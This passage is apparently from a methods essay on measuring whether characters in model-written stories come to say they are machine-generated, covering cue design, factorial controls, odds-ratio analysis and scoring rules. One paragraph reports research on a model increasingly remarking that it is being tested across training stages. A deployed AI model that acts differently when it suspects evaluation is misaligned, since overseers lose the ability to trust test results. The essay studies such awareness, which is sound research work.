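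| Newspaper inside the story | Note under the poem in Clara's newspaper: text generated by the language model Llama 3.1 405B, temperature 1.0, maximum length 800 tokens. |

A colophon is a publisher's note on how a book was made, and demy octavo is a book size. The first lines each have 22 words, though the researcher should also compare their token counts. The setting has to be modern, or the newspaper would be an anachronism. Clara speaks next, and her brother's question lets her talk about the door or about something stranger.

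The newspaper version contains the same technical words as the true metadata, but applies them to a poem. In an invented example, Clara claims to be generated in 30% of continuations after the true metadata, 5% after the colophon and 28% after the newspaper. The rate is 25 percentage points higher after the true metadata than after the colophon, but 23 of those points could come from the topic of language models alone, since the newspaper produces the same increase. Only the other 2 points depend on the note being about this story. Comparing only the true metadata and the colophon could therefore greatly overstate the effect of evidence.

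That comparison may underestimate how closely a character's awareness follows the evidence. Clara can read her newspaper, but a note at the head of the story isn't part of her world, so in a realistic novel she would have no way to know about it.

The colophon controls for the presence of a production note, but it also suggests an ordinary printed book, which might make awareness claims rarer than they would be with no note. Running the paragraph without any opening note would test this. Another version, where the note in Clara's newspaper is about the Norwich printers, would show the effect of the newspaper alone.

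#### When the model's name is wrong

The note that names Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, is only partly false, since a language model is still writing the story. If Clara's awareness follows evidence, she should say that a machine is writing her about as often after this note as after the true one. If she also names Llama after the true note and Qwen after the Qwen note, her claims depend on the metadata, but they show only that the model can repeat a name it was given.

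If she says Llama despite the Qwen label, the information must come from somewhere else, most likely training. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) shows that this can happen outside fiction. The researchers gave four reasoning models false identities, and in 314 of 320 trials the models answered with the correct family name, though never with their exact model name. Two models without reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not clearly recognize what they were. A base model is unlikely to make such corrections, because developers usually collect its training text before they announce its name.

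The researcher can also give all four openings to Qwen, with the same temperature and token limit. This makes the note naming Llama false and the note naming Qwen true without changing their wording. If both models treat the two notes alike, their characters' claims depend on the label's content, not its accuracy.

### Checking the materials

Before running the test, the researcher needs to know whether readers find some of the openings more metafictional than others. Having readers score each opening from 1 to 7 is simple but may miss small differences. Underwood and colleagues report that readers in their earlier work could tell real historical passages from imitations when they saw the two side by side, but not necessarily when they rated passages one at a time. Judging metafiction is a different task, but side-by-side comparison seems sensible here too. Raters would see two openings and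 choose the one in which a character seems more likely to discover that she is fictional.

Four openings make six pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, which Underwood and colleagues use to score answers, turns such choices into a scale. It gives each opening a strength *s* and assumes that

P(raters choose A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If raters chose the true metadata over the newspaper version 60% of the time, the metadata's strength would be 1.5 times the newspaper version's. The researcher could rewrite the newspaper version and test again, aiming for about 50%. An exact match may be impossible, because a note about the story you are reading is self-referential, as metafiction is. The colophon is also self-referential, which is another reason to include it.

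A researcher also needs to measure how often each artifact appears in human and machine text. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared the models' continuations with the original ones. This matches the continuations by subject, genre and position in the text. Position matters because the style of the human texts also shifted between the first part and the second. A researcher could do the same with stories and calculate each artifact's likelihood ratio from the shares of machine and human continuations that contain it.

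A simple program can count loops. Identifying incoherence requires human annotators who don't know the source, as in the study by Dou and colleagues, whose annotators also marked errors in human-written paragraphs. Contradictions are harder to count because people miss most of them. In a check for *Lost in Stories*, two professional web novelists found 171 of 1,000 planted errors, while the automatic checker found 550. The checker doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate surprises, so its count for human stories may include some plot twists.

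Ahuja and colleagues' best detector flagged plot holes over 50% more often in model-written summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in model-written modern adaptations. Taken at face value, these differences give likelihood ratios of a little over 1.5 and 2. A reader who gave a passage a 1% chance of being machine-written would raise that to about 2% after finding a plot hole. Even this small increase is uncertain, because nearly all the models the team tested performed close to chance on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words.

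A contradiction may therefore be a much weaker cue than it seems, and a character who ignores one may be reasoning well. The researcher has to measure these ratios with the same model and sampling settings as the main test, because changing one setting could lower GPT-3's error rate to the human level.

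## How is the experiment built and analysed?

Comparing the true metadata with the Norwich colophon shows what a genuine cue does in Clara's country-house mystery, but not whether it would do the same in a story whose genre already gives characters reason to doubt their world. To test that, the researcher has to vary the genre cues independently of the genuine ones.

### The crossed design

Suppose we add a sentence to Clara's paragraph about a novel on the hall table. In half of the versions the novel's heroine meets her author, and in the other half she meets her uncle. The two sentences differ by one word, and neither gives any information about who wrote the page. Pairing each sentence with each of the two notes gives four versions.

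| Version | Note at the head of the story | Novel on the hall table |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | Publisher's colophon | Heroine meets her uncle |
| Genuine only | True metadata | Heroine meets her uncle |
| Genre only | Publisher's colophon | Heroine meets her author |
| Both | True metadata | Heroine meets her author |

Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial design. Decoys, such as the note in Clara's newspaper, run alongside the four versions as extra controls.

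The researcher then builds the same four versions of many other stories. Sixty stories give 240 openings. A base model and its post-trained counterpart each write 50 continuations of every opening, for a total of 24,000. Each continuation starts in a fresh context, so no earlier run can affect it, and all have the same temperature and length limit.

The wording of the cues should vary from story to story, because an effect that appeared with only one phrasing of the metadata note would be fragile. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a similar example from a test of whether GPT-4 could follow another person's false belief. On one variant, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was on a box instead of in it.

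Lin also warns that models infer a whole situation from small hints. A model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may infer that competitors' prices have changed too. Likewise, a note naming Llama may suggest that the page comes from a collection of AI-written stories, which may contain an unusual number of stories about AI. The note would then work partly as a genre cue. A repetition loop copied from one of the model's own earlier runs doesn't suggest such a collection, so the researcher should repeat the whole experiment with loops as the genuine cue.

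The post-trained model should receive each opening twice, once as plain text and once in its usual chat format with a request to continue the story. If it received only the chat version, it would differ from the base model in its input as well as its training.

Comparing only two stages of training may also not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bharadwaj and Kirk, who tracked how often the open model OLMo 3 produced remarks about being tested at different stages of its training. These remarks were negligible throughout the base model's training. They became much more common after training on example answers, rarer after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and more common again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparing only the first and last stages would have missed the drop in between.

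*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published experiment with a crossed design, though it doesn't involve fictional characters. The researchers asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. They combined 21 temperatures with three styles (factual, neutral and crazy) and three subjects (elephants, unicorns and murlocs, which are video game creatures). Temperature corresponds to the genuine cue, and style to the genre cue. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. If the researchers had varied only the temperature, they couldn't have seen how strongly the answers depended on style.

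### Three outcome measures

#### Free continuations

The most direct measure is the share of continuations in which a character makes an awareness claim. Raters should see the continuation without the opening, because someone who has just read the true metadata may mistake an innocent remark for a hint of awareness. They can't be completely blind to the condition, though, because if Clara repeats the note, they will know which version the continuation came from.

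With 24,000 continuations, the researcher will probably want a language model to do most of the coding. Lin recommends refining the coding instructions on one set of hand-coded texts and checking them on a separate set. Small coding errors matter a lot when claims are rare. If the model wrongly flags 2% of continuations that contain no claim, a story whose characters never claim to be generated will appear to have a 2% rate of such claims.

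Counting also misses changes in very rare events. Suppose a cue makes claims ten times as likely, raising their rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. In 3,000 continuations of each version, the researcher would expect about three claims with the cue and probably none without it.

#### The probability of a fixed sentence

A researcher can detect such small changes without sampling at all, by giving Clara a fixed line and calculating how probable the model finds it:

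log P(line | opening) = sum over *i* of log P(token *i* | opening, tokens 1 to *i* − 1)

The test line might be "A machine is making all of this up." Because a cue can make dialogue of any kind more or less likely, the researcher also scores a control line, "A neighbour is making all of this up." The researcher then compares how much the cue raises the likelihood of each line.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared this method with asking a model for its judgement. One test used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Across six models and four experiments, the probabilities generally did as well as the models' answers or better. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from simple next-word prediction.

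The method's weakness is that it measures only one wording at one place. Clara could become less likely to say the line about the machine but more likely to express the same idea in other words, or she might need two pages to reach it. Using a dozen lines helps only with the first problem. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict. Hu and Levy mention that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one model two days before a conference accepted their paper.

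#### A direct question

If Clara's brother asked her, "Is a machine writing this?", nearly every continuation would contain a usable answer, but the question would give her the idea she is supposed to reach from the evidence. Its yes/no form can also affect her answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting questions in this form significantly changed models' answers across several tasks and in English, German and Polish.

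The question itself is also a genre cue, because characters who ask each other whether they are written belong to metafiction. It appears in all four versions, so even the story with the uncle now contains a genre cue. Comparing answers with and without the genuine cue is still informative, but only about what Clara does after somebody has raised the subject.

An open question such as "What do you make of this?" is less leading. Offering Clara a choice between a house, a dream, a stage and a machine's story, in random order, at least doesn't favour one of them. If she answers "no", that is weak evidence that the model failed to use the cue, partly because characters can be mistaken and partly because, as Hu and Levy argue, a model may fail to report information that affects its probabilities.

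Free continuations should be the main outcome because they are the only measure in which the character raises the subject unprompted. The fixed line can show whether a cue had an effect too small to appear in the continuations, and the direct question can show whether Clara would acknowledge being machine-generated if asked.

### Three patterns of results

The rates in this table are invented. They show the percentage of free continuations in which a character claims to be machine-generated, under three accounts of what causes the claims.

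| Account | Neither cue | Genuine only | Genre only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention alone | 2% | 3% | 30% | 31% |
| Tracking | 2% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Evidence used only inside metafiction | 2% | 3% | 30% | 60% |

If the character's awareness follows convention alone, the genuine cue adds one percentage point in both plain stories and metafiction, while the genre cue adds 28. If awareness tracks the real evidence, the genuine cue adds 18 points in plain stories and 30 in metafiction. In the last row of the table, the genuine cue adds one point in plain stories and 30 in metafiction.

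Researchers usually analyse yes/no outcomes with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rate of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a rate of 2% gives odds of about 0.0204. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 12.3 for the genuine cue in plain stories under tracking. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Account | Odds ratio of genuine cue, plain stories | Odds ratio of genuine cue, metafiction | Second ratio divided by first |
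|---|---|---|---|
| Convention alone | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Tracking | 12.3 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Evidence used only inside metafiction | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The last column measures the interaction, or how much the effect of one cue depends on the other. A value of 1 means no interaction. Under tracking the value is well below 1, so the genuine cue multiplies the odds by less in metafiction, even though it adds more percentage points there. The invented rate with both cues is 60%. It would be 84% if the cues multiplied the odds independently, and 48% if their effects in percentage points added up, so the interaction is negative in odds and positive in percentage points.

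Walter and Belo (2023) explain in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that two treatments that don't interact on one scale do interact on another. The convention row, for example, shows no interaction in percentage points but a ratio of 0.69 in odds.

The odds scale can also create an apparent interaction. If a genuine cue multiplies the odds by 3.5 in every story, it raises a rate of 30% to 60%, but a rate of 2% only to about 7%. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls such a difference in percentage points a mechanical interaction, because it comes from the curve that converts odds into probabilities. If the rate rose from 30% to 60% in metafiction and from 2% to 7% in other stories, the result would look much like evidence used only inside metafiction, although the cue has the same odds ratio in both. To tell the two apart, the researcher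 has to know whether the rate with the cue in other stories is 3% or 7%.

*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale eliminates it, but warns against choosing a scale that nobody can interpret just to remove an interaction. All the interactions in the table are removable. If a cue raised claims in plain stories and lowered them in metafiction, the interaction would not be removable, because no rescaling that keeps the rates in order could make those effects equal.

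Reporting all four rates, and the genuine cue's effect in each kind of story, is therefore better than relying on the interaction alone. The effect in plain stories best separates tracking from the last row: it is 18 points under tracking and one point in the last row. Even the last row doesn't favour convention as a complete explanation, because the model may use the note in both kinds of story but keep Clara quiet in the plain, realistic one, where people don't normally discuss such things. This interpretation would gain support if the fixed line about the machine became much more probable in plain stories too, while remaining rare.

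Small differences between rates are also hardest to detect in plain stories. By the formula that Walter and Belo use, about 60 independent continuations of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 20%, but the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires about 4,000 of each. A result that isn't statistically significant could come from too few stories, so a researcher who wants to conclude that genuine cues do nothing should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, say five percentage points, and check whether the confidence interval excludes an effect that large.

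### The regression

Logistic regression estimates the effects of both cues together. For story *j*, with *p* as the probability of a claim, the formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (β₀ + u_j) + (β₁ + v_j) · genuine + (β₂ + w_j) · genre + (β₃ + x_j) · genuine · genre

The variables "genuine" and "genre" each equal 1 when their cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The β terms describe a typical story. The odds ratio for the genuine cue is exp(β₁) in plain stories and exp(β₁ + β₃) in metafiction, and the interaction ratio is exp(β₃). If every story had exactly the rates in the tracking row, these three ratios would be 12.3, 3.5 and 0.29.

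The letters with a *j* are random effects, which allow each story to differ from the typical one. A gothic novel may have more awareness claims than a police procedural before any cue appears, which u_j captures, and its characters may react more strongly to the metadata, which v_j captures. The regression treats these deviations as draws from a normal distribution around zero. In R, a programming language for statistics, the formula for a comparison of two models with the lme4 package would be:

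`glmer(claim ~ genuine * genre * model + (1 + genuine * genre | story), family = binomial)`

When the condition varies within items, as it does here, Lin advises giving each item its own effect of the condition as well as its own baseline. Lin's sample code, written for a simpler experiment, includes only the separate baselines. If the software can't fit so many terms, the researcher can drop some, starting with the story-specific interaction.

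The odds ratios from this regression apply within a story. When stories differ a lot, these ratios are usually further from 1 than ratios calculated from pooled percentages, so the researcher should also use the fitted regression to calculate average rates across stories.

The analysis doesn't include a random effect for model because two models can't represent language models in general. Lin regards results from fewer than about five independent models as essentially descriptive. The two models here are a base model and its post-trained counterpart, so they aren't independent. The conclusions would apply only to those two models.

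### Why a thousand samples from one story are not enough

Generating another thousand continuations of Clara's story is much easier than writing another story, but it only makes the rate for Clara's story more precise. It doesn't show whether the governess or the vicar would behave in the same way.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as a formula for test questions, which applies equally to stories. With *n* stories and *K* samples of each:

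variance of the average = (variance between stories + average sampling variance / *K*) / *n*

Adding stories reduces both terms inside the brackets, but adding samples reduces only the second. Suppose the genuine cue raises the average rate from 2% to 20%, and this 18-percentage-point effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across stories.

| Stories | Samples of each version per story | Samples of each version in total | Standard error of the cue's average effect |
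|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 15 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | about 2.5 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | about 2.1 points |

Spreading the same thousand samples over 50 stories instead of one makes the estimate about six times as precise. Taking fifty times as many samples from those 50 stories hardly improves it further. Using one story is worse than the table suggests, because a single story gives no information about how much stories vary. Treating its thousand samples as independent would give a standard error of only about 1.3 points.

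Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication. Psycholinguists have known a version of it since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers generalise from a few words or sentences as if these were the whole language. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) makes the same point about a benchmark of mathematical word problems and recommends mixed models like the one above. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated samples may be independent draws from the model's distribution, given the prompt and the settings, but they still aren't like answers from different people.

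Whether results vary more between openings or between repeated samples from the same opening depends on the outcome measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 answers from each of 12 models to each of ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt explained about 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling about 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. These figures may understate the differences between stories, because all ten prompts concerned the same bottle, and a new story is more like a new object than a new phrasing. A small pilot with real stories would show how many samples to take from each one.

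Every story appears in all four versions, so the researcher can compare versions of the same story. A story full of awareness claims in every version adds little noise to the estimated effect. Under Miller's formula for two models answering the same questions, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the variance of the difference compared with uncorrelated scores, if both sets of scores have equal variance.

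Lowering the temperature to get steadier results would be a mistake. At temperature 0 each opening has, in principle, only one continuation, so a claim that appeared in 30% of continuations at a higher temperature would appear either always or never. In Miller's example of a true/false test, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the variance between questions. Resampling cannot reduce this variance.

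### Counting every sample

The Harry Potter continuation from 2022 was selected twice. Janus picked a favourite branch, and *Janus' GPT Wrangling* then quoted only the best parts of it. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader wanted some indication of how many branches Janus had considered. Another called the passage "selected on the dependent variable", meaning that people had picked it for the property it was supposed to demonstrate.

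Janus usually measures selection in bits. Choosing one of four continuations is 2 bits, so ten such choices amount to 20 bits, or one path out of about a million. A third reader objected that counting only the choices along the final path leaves out the search on abandoned branches. If somebody finds a good passage early, examines hundreds of alternatives and then returns to it, the passage is still the best of hundreds. Other readers replied that Janus's figure describes the process, but the objection holds for any count taken from the finished text alone.

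A researcher who browses enough continuations will almost certainly find a striking transcript. If 2% of continuations contain an awareness claim when neither cue is present, the chance of finding at least one claim among 100 continuations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The researcher therefore has to fix the number of samples in advance and count all of them. Loom remains useful for exploring ideas, but the main count can't include continuations from a branch that somebody chose because it looked promising.

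Discarding failed samples is a form of selection too. Haase and colleagues excluded 130 of their 12,000 responses because the scoring service timed out. That 1.1% loss hardly matters in their experiment, but a similar loss could matter when only 2% of continuations contain a claim, especially if most of the lost samples came from one version. Repetition loops are a particular problem because the model may continue the loop, so that no character speaks. The main analysis should count such a continuation as containing no claim. A second analysis can give the rate among continuations in which a character speaks, with a warning that the cue has affected which ones qualify.

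Openings and analyses also shouldn't be selected for their results. A researcher who tries thirty stories and keeps the ten in which the metadata had an effect has selected on the outcome, as Janus did. Stories from the pilot should stay out of the main experiment, and Lin asks researchers to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned. Three outcome measures, two models, two kinds of story and three types of genuine cue give 36 possible comparisons. If none of the effects were real, about two comparisons would be significant at the 5% level on average. Lin recommends registering one or a few main comparisons before collecting data, correcting for their number, and labelling the rest as exploratory. Here the main comparison would be the genuine cue's effect on free continuations of plain stories.

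### Generated, dreaming or on stage

A repetition loop is unsettling whatever its cause, so it might lead Clara to say that she is dreaming, acting in a play or losing her mind. Claims of being generated could become more frequent only because all strange claims do. Raters should therefore record which kind of unreality a character claims. Psychologists call this discriminant validation, a check that a measure doesn't respond equally to things it isn't supposed to measure.

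The table shows invented rates for plain stories, assuming that no continuation contains more than one kind of claim.

| Claim | Without the cue | After a cue with a specific effect | After a cue that only unsettles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being generated | 2% | 20% | 8% |
| Dreaming | 4% | 5% | 16% |
| Being on stage | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Both cues increase claims of being generated. But the first cue raises their share of all unreality claims from 29% to 77%, while the second leaves it at 29% because it makes each kind of claim four times as common. A character who shows the second pattern is sensitive to the cue, but nothing in her response connects the cue with a machine that writes text. The researcher can use the same kind of regression to test whether the genuine cue raises the odds of a generation claim more than the odds of the other two kinds of claim.

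The check is easier to pass with metadata than with loops. The vocabulary of a note containing the words "generated by the language model" is enough to favour claims about machines over claims about dreams, so the specific effect has to be larger than the one the same words produce in Clara's newspaper. A loop of ordinary words has no such vocabulary, so a specific response to it is more impressive.

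The researcher should also include a cue for dreaming, such as a staircase that leads back to the same landing. This cue should raise claims of dreaming more than claims of being generated. If it raises both equally, either the raters can't tell the categories apart or the model treats them as interchangeable, and failing to find a specific effect of the genuine cue would then mean little. Before they see any data, raters also need a rule for characters whose setting gives them no ready words for a language model. A Victorian governess, for example, knows about dreams and theatres, but might express a correct suspicion that she is machine-generated by describing an unseen author or a mechanical pen.

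## How can a character's account of its own mechanism be scored?

A fictional governess who blames a mechanical pen may have described a language model fairly well, or only an author. To compare such explanations, a researcher needs a rule for interpreting them that doesn't depend on how much the reader wants the character to be right.

### Three classes of statement

Each assertion about how the character or its world comes into being goes into one of three classes. The first is for correct statements about what language models do: they produce text token by token, choose at random among possible continuations and work from a limited stretch of earlier text. The second is for stock science fiction, which covers servers that run a physical world, programmers who act as gods, glitches and escapes. It can also include any other definite but wrong mechanism. The third is for statements too vague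 to score. The lines in this table are invented.

| Subject | Correct | Stock science fiction | Too vague to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the world is made | "A machine adds one word, looks over all the words so far and adds another." | "A computer is calculating every atom in this room." | "Something is making all this." |
| Chance | "It drew that word at random. Another draw, and I'd have said no." | "Every choice we make splits the universe." | "Nothing here is certain." |
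| Memory | "The machine can no longer see our first chapter." | "The programmers wiped our memories." | "I can't remember how this began." |

Most of the difficulty in scoring is in separating correct statements from vague ones. It helps to ask whether the statement would still be true if a human novelist had written the page. "I exist only in words" would be, so it earns no credit. It also helps to ask whether the statement would be true if the character lived in a physics simulation. "A machine makes everything I see" would be false of a novelist's page but true of a simulation, so it counts as a claim of awareness but not as a description of the mechanism.

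Characters don't have to use technical terms. Many tokens are whole words, so a governess who says "word" instead of "token" is close enough. But a character gets no credit for an idea that the prompt supplied. The Trurl prompt already contains the word "simulated", so it doesn't count when Trurl repeats it.

### The Harry Potter passage

In the continuation that Janus picked out, Professor Quirrell teaches Harry "Dittomancy", the creation of magical books that contain infinitely many possible worlds. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* presents the passage as the closest its author had seen characters come to working out that they are in GPT-3. Below are six ideas from the passage, first as a generous reader might interpret them and then as scored under the rules above.

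| Line or idea | Generous reading | Strict class |
|---|---|---|
| The book holds "an entire collection of possible narrative branches" | The tree of continuations that a model can produce | Too vague: a human author can also write a book with branching plots |
| Spirits are "self-aware solely on the book's pages" | Characters exist only in generated text | Too vague: this fits the characters of any novel |
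| "Magic is a map of a probability, but anything can draw" | The model computes probabilities and the software draws a token | Too vague: the next sentences mention gestures and patterns of ink, so "draw" seems to mean sketch |
| A creature comes from "the symbols spreading across the page" | Text appears token by token | Too vague: a pen does this too |
| A "nonsense machine" tells of an event that precedes its own cause, after which history becomes consistent again | A model makes a mistake and then invents a reason for it | Stock science fiction: a time paradox |
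| Reading the page sets off "a huge probability wave" that creates a universe | Sampling creates the world as the story goes along | Stock science fiction: quantum physics and a physical universe |

The generous reader finds six hits and the strict one finds none. The nonsense machine is the hardest to score. It resembles the Victorian phone, where GPT-3 made an error and then wrote a reason for it into the story. But human authors also improvise explanations for things they have already written, and the Harry Potter books include a time-travel device, so the model had a more obvious source for the idea than its own workings. A rater who still thinks the line deserves credit should have to cite a rule written before anyone read the passage.

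The imagery of branches could also come from Janus, who chose the path through this story's tree in Loom and may have preferred continuations that mentioned branches. If so, the finished text reflects Janus's knowledge of the mechanism as well as the model's.

### Trurl and Klapaucius

The Trurl dialogues in *Situational awareness example* contain much more computer vocabulary but hardly anything about text. Trurl claims to analyse all of existence with "several trillion trillion Turing Machines" (a Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer). Klapaucius claims a similar ability, and Trurl recalls the "perfect Quantum Turing Machine" at the heart of Klapaucius's computer. These are stock science fiction, and they describe computers the characters own, not one that might be producing them. The worry that other multiverses "may themselves be trying to Interfere with us" is also stock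 science fiction and doesn't describe a computer that might be producing the characters.

Two passages loosely resemble a description of how a language model works. Under a heading about a "prediction game", Trurl and Klapaucius propose to gather all they know and make predictions. This sounds like next-token prediction, but it is too vague to count because scientists and gamblers do the same. A little later, Trurl asks whether more "Predictability" would let them break out into "Unpredictability", and Klapaucius answers that the trick is to find "the optimum mix". The mix is the right amount of reality to put into their process without making it explode. Nothing in the passage connects it with choosing words, though a reader who has just been adjusting a model's temperature setting will think of temperature.

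In a session that combined code-davinci-002 with GPT-4, an audience of 1,281 people votes on the path the heroes should take. Under the strict rules, this counts as a definite but wrong mechanism, because the audience chooses the most popular option, whereas sampling involves no audience and sometimes picks an unpopular one. It is the easiest example to mistake for a correct account, because the three options receive 1,083, 86 and 12 votes, and their shares of the votes cast (about 92%, 7% and 1%) look like a model's probabilities for three continuations. (The votes add up to 1,181, so a hundred people seem to have abstained.) The winning option is a sum that runs from 1 to 162, the sort of list that a model can get stuck in. GPT-4 explained it as a sign that the audience was curious about the sum.

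GPT-4's plans for the pair include overloading the simulation by making it compute a vast number of particles. That could work against a computer that simulates physics, but a language model does about the same amount of work for a sentence about a trillion particles as for an equally long sentence about three. The plan therefore describes a physics simulation rather than a language model. GPT-4 also proposes that the heroes hack their own code, but Chakrabarti had already added a line about "algorithmic loopholes in the code" to steer it towards software, so the talk of code wouldn't count even if it were right.

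A character can also use technical terms correctly without describing its own mechanism. In the other set of dialogues, Blueshell explains that the murderous AI had an objective function made of several weighted goals. Engineers do build systems like that, but Blueshell is describing the story's villain, not how the text was generated. Even in the best line, about the story the AI is writing, Blueshell identifies a machine author without saying how it writes.

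### Preventing generous scoring

The researcher should write the rules, with examples and decisions on hard cases, before generating the stories that count. Two raters then classify each line separately. Their raw agreement can mislead, because most lines will be vague. Suppose each rater calls 80% of lines vague, 15% science fiction and 5% correct. Two raters who assigned these labels at random would agree on 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 66.5% of lines. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

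kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree on 85% of lines, kappa is 0.185/0.335, or about 0.55. That is only a little over half of the possible improvement over chance, and the raters probably disagree about many of the few lines that matter.

Two raters can agree because both are too generous. A researcher can check for this by mixing in human-written metafiction without telling the raters which lines came from where. Fiction from before 2018 is best, because few novelists could then have read about today's language models. Any description in it that seems correct is a coincidence or a sign that the scoring rules are too loose. The real chapters of the Harry Potter fan novel that GPT-3 was imitating would be a good comparison for Quirrell's lecture. Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965) would be a demanding one, because one of its characters builds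 a machine that writes poetry.

Suppose the raters call 30 of 500 generated lines correct and 25 of 500 human-written ones. The rates are 6% and 5%, and the difference of one percentage point is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4 points. The generated characters would then have shown no special insight, even though a page of their 30 correct lines might suggest otherwise.

### Why correct vocabulary is weak evidence

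Even if a character does produce more correct lines than expected, they may come only from the model's training text. GPT-3's training text already included discussions of GPT-2, and people have since written much more about how these models work. A character could recite an introductory guide to tokens, sampling and context windows even if the model used no evidence about the current story.

Suppose a novelist reads such a guide and writes, by hand, a heroine who accurately explains how language models work and says that one is generating her. If she were scored only on general facts about language models, she would get full marks even though she is wrong about herself.

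Facts about the particular model make slightly better test questions. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok. Small changes between versions of one model family can also alter how a sentence splits, so the researcher needs the exact tokenizer to mark the answer. But a word splits the same way every time a given model reads it, and the model may have learned a published result in training. An invented surname makes a better question, because the training data is unlikely to list its tokens.

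Run-specific facts are better still, because they change between runs even when the model stays the same. If Clara says that the story so far has 3,000 tokens, she might be right in this run and wrong in the next. She could know from general knowledge what a token is and how long stories usually are, but not how long this one has become.

### Test items with known answers

The researcher can have Clara's brother ask her about the current run. A direct question is less of a problem here than in a test of awareness, because "How much has been written so far?" doesn't give away the answer. She may reply in words or pages, and the researcher then converts her answer to tokens.

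| Question | How the researcher knows the answer | What the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the text so far? | Counts it with the model's tokenizer | Only the text |
| How much room is left? | Subtracts the count from the context window | The text and the size of the window |
| Which earlier scene has dropped out? | Checks the text actually sent to the model | The scenes that remain, and some sign that the missing one existed |
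| Will the text be cut off? | Records why the generation stopped | The length limit and an estimate of what is still to come |

#### Length and remaining room

Lengths should vary widely, because a character who always says "about 4,000 tokens" will look well informed if most stories have about 4,000 tokens. One way to allow for this is to compare her average error with that of the best constant guess:

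skill = 1 − (character's average error / constant guess's average error)

If the stories are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens long, the best constant guess is 4,000, which is off by 4,200 tokens on average. If Clara's average error is 2,100 tokens, her skill is 0.5. A skill of zero would mean she does no better than the constant guess. Another model should answer the same questions from the same text, because any careful reader can estimate length.

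*BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether AI agents keep track of their budgets, has a useful format for the question about remaining room. Its prompt asks whether the agent can finish a task within a token limit and, if so, for a lowest and a highest estimate of the tokens it still needs. The interval should be as narrow as possible while still containing the true number, which discourages safe but useless answers like "between one page and a million". The prompt also supplies the tokens used in every earlier turn, so a researcher who wants to know whether Clara can judge the length herself has to leave those figures out.

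#### The scene that dropped out

According to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), people who use chat interfaces may not know when they have exceeded the context window, and system instructions and earlier conversation take up part of the advertised space. The researcher should therefore run the model directly and decide exactly which pages it receives.

Suppose the story contained a fire, a wedding, a burglary and a telegram, and the page with the fire no longer fits in the model's context. Clara's brother asks which of the four the writer can no longer see. The model can correctly infer that it is the fire, because the other three are still in its context. But if he adds a shipwreck that never happened, neither it nor the fire is in the context, so Clara can tell them apart only if a later page still hints at the fire, perhaps by mentioning a smell of smoke in the curtains. The researcher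 can include that clue in half of the stories. If Clara distinguishes the fire from the shipwreck only when the clue is present, her answer follows the evidence.

#### The cut-off

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) describes a suitable way to record each run. If the model would have stopped by itself after *T* tokens and the researcher's limit is *C* tokens, the recorded length is the smaller of *T* and *C*. A separate code shows how the run ended. The text is cut off when *T* is greater than *C*.

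The software enforces *C*, and the model doesn't receive the limit unless somebody writes it into the prompt. This provides a check on the experiment. If a coin toss sets the limit at 100 or 2,000 tokens and nothing in the text reveals which, Clara's predictions shouldn't depend on the limit. If they do, information about the limit has leaked. A second set of stories can state the limit at the top. Clara then has a fair chance to predict the cut-off, and her success would depend on how well the model can predict the length of its own continuation.

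### How accurately models report length and context

None of the published experiments on these abilities uses fictional characters. They ask models directly, usually as assistants, and the results are mostly poor.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had three small models write summaries of US government reports, with requested lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each of the 1,000 summaries back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length in tokens. All three models made larger errors on longer summaries. *TASE* (2025) found a similar decline with single sentences. Models including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 counted short sentences well but became steadily less accurate as the sentences got longer. In the summary study, Llama 3.1 8B was much better at counting words than tokens, which is a good reason to let Clara give lengths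 in words.

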